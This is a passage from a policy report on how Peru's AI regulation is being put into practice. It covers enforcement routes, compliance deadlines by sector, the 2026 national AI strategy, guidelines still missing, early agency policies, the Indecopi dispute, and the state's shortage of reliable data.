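Article 36 allows people who believe an AI system has harmed them to go to either of these authorities, the police's cybercrime division, or any other body with jurisdiction, without first going to the secretariat. This is probably the better route for an applicant who wants a penalty, since the secretariat could only forward the file. Alerting the secretariat is more useful when the problem affects many people and the applicant mainly wants the bank to change its practice.

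Other breaches would be harder to punish. If the bank kept no record of its model's data sources and logic, it might not be breaking any other law, so there would be no obvious way to fine it. Some of the outright bans have the same problem. A chatbot that manipulated people's political opinions without misusing personal data or deceiving consumers might fall outside every existing regime, even though Article 23 prohibits it. By contrast, the data-protection authority could act against a shop that scanned the faces of passers-by, because the shop would be handling biometric data.

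If a ministry introduced a system for ranking poor households without the compulsory impact assessment, the secretariat could report the responsible officials to the Comptroller. A family that lost benefits could also complain to the data-protection authority if the ministry had misused the family's records. Neither the report nor the complaint would automatically stop the system or restore the benefits, and the regulation creates no separate appeal against an AI-assisted decision.

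### Proposals to change the law

Only a law, or a norm with the rank of law, could give the secretariat its own power to fine. At least two bills from the 2025–26 session are relevant. Bill 13553/2025-CR, which CONCYTEC reviewed in March 2026, would amend Article 4 of Law 31814, the source of the secretariat's authority over AI. Bill 14544/2025-CR concerns control over AI and liability for the harm it causes.

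The government can also change the law by legislative decree, which has the same rank as a law passed by Congress. Congress must first delegate the power to legislate on a given subject, but it does not have to vote on each decree. The Digital Government Law of 2018, part of the secretariat's legal framework, is a legislative decree.

Congress delegated legislative powers again in Law 32527, and *Decreto Legislativo Nº 1741* (El Peruano, 2026) shows that Jerí's government was using them in February 2026. A legislative decree could in principle give the secretariat inspectors and the power to impose fines, but only if the delegation covered that subject. An ordinary supreme decree could make impact assessments compulsory for private firms, but it could not give the secretariat a new power to punish firms that skipped them.

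## How much of the regulation has been put into practice?

By December 2026 the regulation's bans had been in force for more than ten months. Its specific duties had applied since September to the central state and to private uses of AI in five sectors. The government approved a national AI strategy four months early, but it seems to have missed the deadline for ethical guidelines. At least two public bodies adopted the AI policies that the regulation requires. There seem to be no public figures on how many others did, or on whether banks, clinics and schools now tell people when they use a high-risk system.

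### The timetable

The decree from the Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros gives most public bodies and companies between one and four years from September 2025 to carry out the specific duties. The deadlines depend on the type of public body and, for private organisations, on sector and firm size.

| Deadline | Public bodies | Private developers and implementers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 September 2026 | The executive, Congress, the courts and autonomous constitutional bodies | Health, education, justice, security, economy and finance |
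| 10 September 2027 | The social health insurer, regional governments, public universities, state-owned companies and other state entities | Transport, commerce and labour; small firms |
| 10 September 2028 | Municipalities of types A, B and C | Production, agriculture, energy and mining; microenterprises |
| 10 September 2029 | None | All other uses |
| Optional | Municipalities of types D to G, the smallest | None |

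A small firm has annual sales of between 150 and 1,700 tax units (a tax unit is an amount the government uses to set thresholds), and a microenterprise sells less than that. The smallest municipalities can apply the duties "according to their resources and capacities", with no deadline, so their residents may never gain a right to be told about a high-risk system that their municipality runs.

The schedule postpones only Article 25, on notices and explanations, and Articles 28 to 33, which contain the specific duties of public bodies and private firms. The bans, the general principles, the list of high-risk uses and the secretariat's monitoring powers all took effect on 22 January 2026. A company in the last group therefore has until 2029 to start explaining its high-risk systems, but is already forbidden to manipulate people with AI. Article 7 has also required human oversight in general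 terms since January, but the rule that trained staff must be able to overrule a high-risk system applies only from each group's deadline.

The timetable has some odd results. Private banks had to comply in September 2026, but state-owned banks have until 2027 because they count as state companies. The social health insurer also has a year longer than private clinics.

Some of the deadlines are unclear. The timetable for the private sector refers to uses of AI "in the sectors of" health, finance and so on, so a bank's hiring software might fall under finance, with a 2026 deadline, or labour, with a 2027 one. A separate rule for small firms gives a small lender an extra year, but it would give a small mining supplier only until 2027, when the sector rule allows until 2028. The decree does not specify which rule prevails. The later date is the more sensible reading, since the government presumably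 wanted to help small firms.

### What the government had to produce

The regulation also assigned tasks to the government. The provisions on the two national strategies and the ethical guidelines took effect the day after publication, more than four months before the bans did, so that the government could prepare. In the table below, "unconfirmed" means there is no firm evidence either way.

| Product | Due | Position in December 2026 |
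|---|---|---|
| National AI strategy (ENIA) | 10 September 2026 | Approved, published on 1 May 2026 |
| National data governance strategy | 10 September 2026 | Draft in 2025; approval unconfirmed |
| Ethical guidelines | About 1 June 2026 | No sign of approval |
| Guidelines on algorithmic transparency | No date | Unconfirmed |
| Rules on impact assessments | No date | Unconfirmed |
| Sandbox for testing AI systems | No date | Unconfirmed |
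| Procedure for public alerts | No date | Unconfirmed |
| Annual report to Congress | Last working day of March | 2026 report unconfirmed |

### The national AI strategy

The PCM approved the National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2026–2030 (ENIA) through Ministerial Resolution 152-2026-PCM. An earlier strategy, drafted for 2021–2026, was never approved, according to León Pacheco.

The strategy aims to organise, promote and oversee the state's use of AI, according to Andina's *Peru* (2026), a news report on its approval. The secretariat oversees the strategy, which applies to all public bodies. Companies, universities and citizens can use it as a reference for their own projects.

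Each public body must appoint an AI officer to coordinate the work, oversee the body's systems and look after ethical and quality standards. The body must then write an AI action plan, covering at least three years, that assesses its situation and sets out objectives, indicators and priority projects. Andina reported no national numerical targets. If the targets are mainly in the separate plans, someone will have to collect and compare them to tell whether the strategy is working.

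The order of these steps also makes quick results unlikely. The PCM had 90 working days, until about mid-September 2026, to approve guidelines on the AI officer's profile and functions. A ministry that waited for the guidelines would have appointed its officer, and then started its plan, only after its duties under the regulation had begun. Ministries must also fit the work into their existing budgets and capacities. Few had filled the similar post of data-governance officer by 2025.

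The resolution creates an "AI Peru Catalogue", through which the state will share data, models and AI tools under open standards. This partly answers León Pacheco's criticism that the 2025 draft had no measures on managing data, such as specialised AI catalogues, and no common standards to let public bodies work together.

### The data strategy and the missing guidelines

León Pacheco thought the draft strategy might have left out data because the secretariat was writing a separate data governance strategy at the same time. That draft was much more specific, proposing an open-data law with penalties, quality standards and audits for public data, compulsory publication of the most valuable datasets, and a national platform for advanced analytics and machine learning.

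The regulation required the PCM to approve the data strategy by the same date as the ENIA. It is unclear whether it did so. At least two state data services were waiting for the strategy in 2025, including a programme to help public bodies update and exchange their data.

The ethical guidelines were due within 180 working days, by about 1 June 2026, but the secretariat does not appear to have approved them. It could have built on Gobierno del Perú's *Estándares Éticos de la IA para el Gobierno Digital de Perú* (2024), which set out principles of human dignity, fairness, transparency, robustness and responsibility, and discussed what to do when they conflict. That document predates the regulation by nine months and covers digital government, whereas the regulation calls for guidelines on developing, deploying and using AI in general.

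The missing ethical guidelines probably do less harm than late guidance on transparency or impact assessments would. A company can behave ethically without official guidelines, but it is harder to guess how much detail it must give when explaining a credit score, or how much it may withhold to protect trade secrets, as Article 25 also requires. The regulation leaves these questions to transparency guidelines that have no due date, although the duty itself started in September 2026.

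Public bodies must also carry out impact assessments. The secretariat must set supplementary rules for these, but again has no deadline. A ministry that assesses a system before those rules exist has to choose its own method and may later have to redo the work. This is less of a problem for private firms, because their assessments are voluntary and Article 32 lets them use a tool they already have.

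### The sandbox, the alert channel and the report to Congress

Any developer will be able to apply to use the sandbox with a project on an eligible theme, such as algorithms for strategic sectors, tools that make businesses more productive, or security and defence. The secretariat must first work with other public bodies on the rules for choosing projects and granting exemptions from existing regulations. For a medical AI sandbox, for example, the health authorities would presumably have to agree to relax their requirements. This makes the sandbox harder to deliver than a guideline that the secretariat can issue alone.

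The online AI channel is meant to publish information about AI in Peru and receive alerts from the public. The secretariat has no deadline for writing the alert procedure, so a web page alone would not show that anyone was reading the alerts and passing them on.

The first annual report to Congress's science committee after the regulation took effect was due on 31 March 2026, a month before the government published the ENIA. The report due in March 2027 will be the first that can describe the strategy in operation, and it would be an obvious place to publish the missing compliance figures.

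### What happened in September 2026

The first deadline appears to have passed without an extension. *Habrá más control a créditos bancarios que se otorguen con IA* (Ramirez Huancayo, 2026), published in the business newspaper Gestión on 14 September, reported that it had expired on 10 September for private organisations that develop or deploy AI in the economy and finance sector.

Public messages before the deadline were not entirely consistent. Andina's video notice *Ley de inteligencia artificial en Perú* (2026) said that the five sectors had to "begin" their compulsory adaptation on 10 September. Under the decree, the one-year period for adapting ended on that date, so a bank that began work then was already late. Óscar Montezuma (2026), who runs the consultancy Niubox, described the date more accurately in *Tablero digital 2026* as the first deadline for compulsory compliance.

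Montezuma also pointed out that the rules might soon change again, because the government had asked Congress for powers to legislate on cybersecurity, digital governance, open finance and financial inclusion. A firm preparing for the AI regulation therefore had some reason to do the minimum and wait, although the request did not suspend any of its duties.

SUNAT, the national tax and customs agency, approved an AI policy on 30 July, about six weeks before the deadline (SUNAT, 2026). Its resolution cites Article 28, which requires every public body to adopt a policy on the safe, responsible and ethical use of AI. SUNAT's digital-government committee, which agreed in June that the policy was needed, must now put it into effect, monitor it and evaluate compliance.

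The public pension office, ONP, also approved a policy in 2026, according to Colombia's Universidad de los Andes, which catalogues documents on AI in the public sector. The policy applies to all ONP staff and covers bias, transparency, human oversight and risk. It includes an AI management system, which is the subject of the ISO standard that public bodies must follow when they develop AI. The consumer agency Indecopi has its own guidelines for staff, which the university describes in *Guidelines for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

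These examples show that some agencies took the regulation seriously, but not how typical those agencies were. SUNAT and ONP are national bodies that handle large amounts of personal data, so they had more reason than most to act early. Adopting a policy is also one of the easier duties, and an agency can do it without assessing its high-risk systems, training staff to overrule them or telling the public about them.

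Even less is known about the private sector. Morales Cáceres (2026) wrote in *Las empresas en Perú frente a la IA*, shortly before the deadline, that the new duties would require companies to involve their personal-data officers more. This is a practical way to start, because credit and medical systems depend on personal data and companies face a more credible threat of fines under data-protection law than under the AI regulation. But this is advice, and there seem to be no published figures on how many banks, clinics, schools or security firms have changed anything.

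Compliance is hard for outsiders to check, partly because of the rules. A private firm must keep a record of each high-risk system, but it does not have to send the record to the secretariat or declare that it has complied. The government also dropped a proposed public list of state AI systems. Unless the secretariat asks for information and publishes what it learns, outsiders have to rely on announcements, news reports and their own dealings with a bank or ministry.

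### The dispute over Indecopi

There seems to be no public record of the secretariat handling an alert or of anyone being penalized for breaking the AI regulation. The closest thing to a test case involves Indecopi, which uses AI in some of its investigations. According to *Uso de IA en procesos sancionadores* (Rosales Diaz, 2026), in July 2026 a PCM report reopened a debate about whether public bodies can use AI in proceedings that lead to penalties. Specialists disagreed on whether existing law allows Indecopi to do so.

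The argument concerns due process for the accused and the principle of legality, under which a public body needs a legal basis for its actions. The AI regulation doesn't clearly settle it. Its list of high-risk uses doesn't include proceedings that lead to fines, though the list's catch-all clause could cover them. Indecopi's specific duties had not yet started in July, but the general principles of transparency and human oversight already applied.

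Indecopi is also one of the authorities people can complain to about AI. A company that Indecopi fined for misusing AI might challenge the fine by arguing that Indecopi had itself used AI improperly. The secretariat could reduce that risk with a binding opinion on how public bodies may use AI in such cases.

### Peru's place in the Global Index

The best-known international comparison, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), assessed 135 countries and jurisdictions. It credits Peru's decree with obligations across 13 indicators, the widest coverage in the Global South. In a foreword, Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, calls Peru's law one of the most comprehensive binding AI laws in the Global South.

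The index measures written rules and some evidence of practice. Researchers in each region gathered more than 68,000 data points on five subjects: inclusion, ethics and sustainability, work and skills, safety, and the use of AI in public services. For the 17 indicators on government policy, they recorded whether a policy was binding, what it covered, and whether it had an implementing body, a plan, a budget and monitoring. Other indicators cover the work of civil society groups and conditions in the country. A country loses points if there is credible evidence that its government uses AI systems that pose an unacceptable risk.

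But the index could measure little of Peru's regulation except the text. The data cover November 2023 to 30 September 2025. The government published the decree only three weeks before that period ended, and the bans took effect almost four months after it ended. The 13 indicators are therefore good evidence that the regulation covers many subjects, but not that anyone complies with it. The index also does not assess individual AI systems or the conduct of companies, so even a later edition would not directly show whether Peruvian banks explain their credit scores.

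Its global results are a reason for caution about whether rules are put into practice. Where a country had an active framework on a subject, Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases, and in only 45% in the Global South. Binding rules accounted for 22% of the cases in the Global South in which a framework covered a subject, compared with 58% in the Global North. Peru stands out partly because few comparable countries have made their AI rules compulsory.

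Robert Opp, the chief digital officer of the UN Development Programme, argues in another foreword that weak implementation in developing countries often reflects a lack of money, infrastructure and technical staff, not simply a lack of ambition. This fits Peru, where the government ordered public bodies to carry out the regulation without extra funds.

### The state's shortage of good data

In a report for Hiperderecho published the month the government issued the regulation, León Pacheco argued that the regulation assumes the state can build and run AI systems, though the state mostly lacks the reliable data this requires. Peru had won the regional race to regulate AI, León Pacheco wrote, but had not built the data infrastructure to put the rules into practice.

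According to the report, 96 of 378 public entities had not created an account on the national open-data platform by July 2025. The platform ran on obsolete technology, and few of its files were in formats that computers can process easily. The PCM, which supervises the whole system, had published no datasets there.

The government also met only one of the seven 2024 targets for data that León Pacheco examined in the national digital transformation policy. It automated the supply of 22% of datasets, against a target of 7%. It missed three others, including the target for 30% of public entities to publish data automatically, which only 11.9% did. It had no result for the remaining three, in some cases because the service had not started.

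Some of the evidence is weaker because the secretariat had not published the full results of its survey of public bodies' digital assets, so León Pacheco had to rely on extracts in other official documents. The report's text and table also contradict each other on how many ministries publish datasets and how many use open data. Those two figures are therefore unusable, though the main finding doesn't depend on them.

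Poor data would make several duties hard to perform. For example, a welfare agency cannot check whether a ranking system is unfair to families in remote areas if its records leave many of them out. The report describes conditions in 2024 and 2025, before any of the duties applied, so it does not measure compliance. It gives good reason to expect slow progress from the state, but it has little bearing on private banks, which hold their own data.

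### The government's view

The secretariat defended the existing arrangements in early 2026, when Congress asked for its opinion on Bill 13553/2025-CR. The bill, by Congresswoman Jhakeline Ugarte Mamani, would have changed one line of Law 31814 to promote a "progressive", rights-protecting and collaborative AI ecosystem. It would also have given the government 60 days to amend the regulation to match, but it would not have given the secretariat new powers.

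The secretariat replied in *Opinión sobre el Proyecto de Ley N° 13553/2025-CR* (Falconi Galvez, 2026) that the change was merely declaratory, because the law and regulation already provided for gradual development guided by ethical principles. It added that the bill identified no gap in the rules and that repeating their content could create legal uncertainty.

The secretariat was probably right about the bill, since its three new adjectives would not have helped a ministry or a bank to comply. The timetable is also gradual, as the secretariat argued, but that helps only if organisations can use the extra time to learn what the authority expects of them. The first group seems to have reached its deadline without the ethical guidelines, which were due three months earlier. Regional governments, public universities and companies in transport and commerce have until September 2027, which gives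 the secretariat another year to publish any missing guidance.
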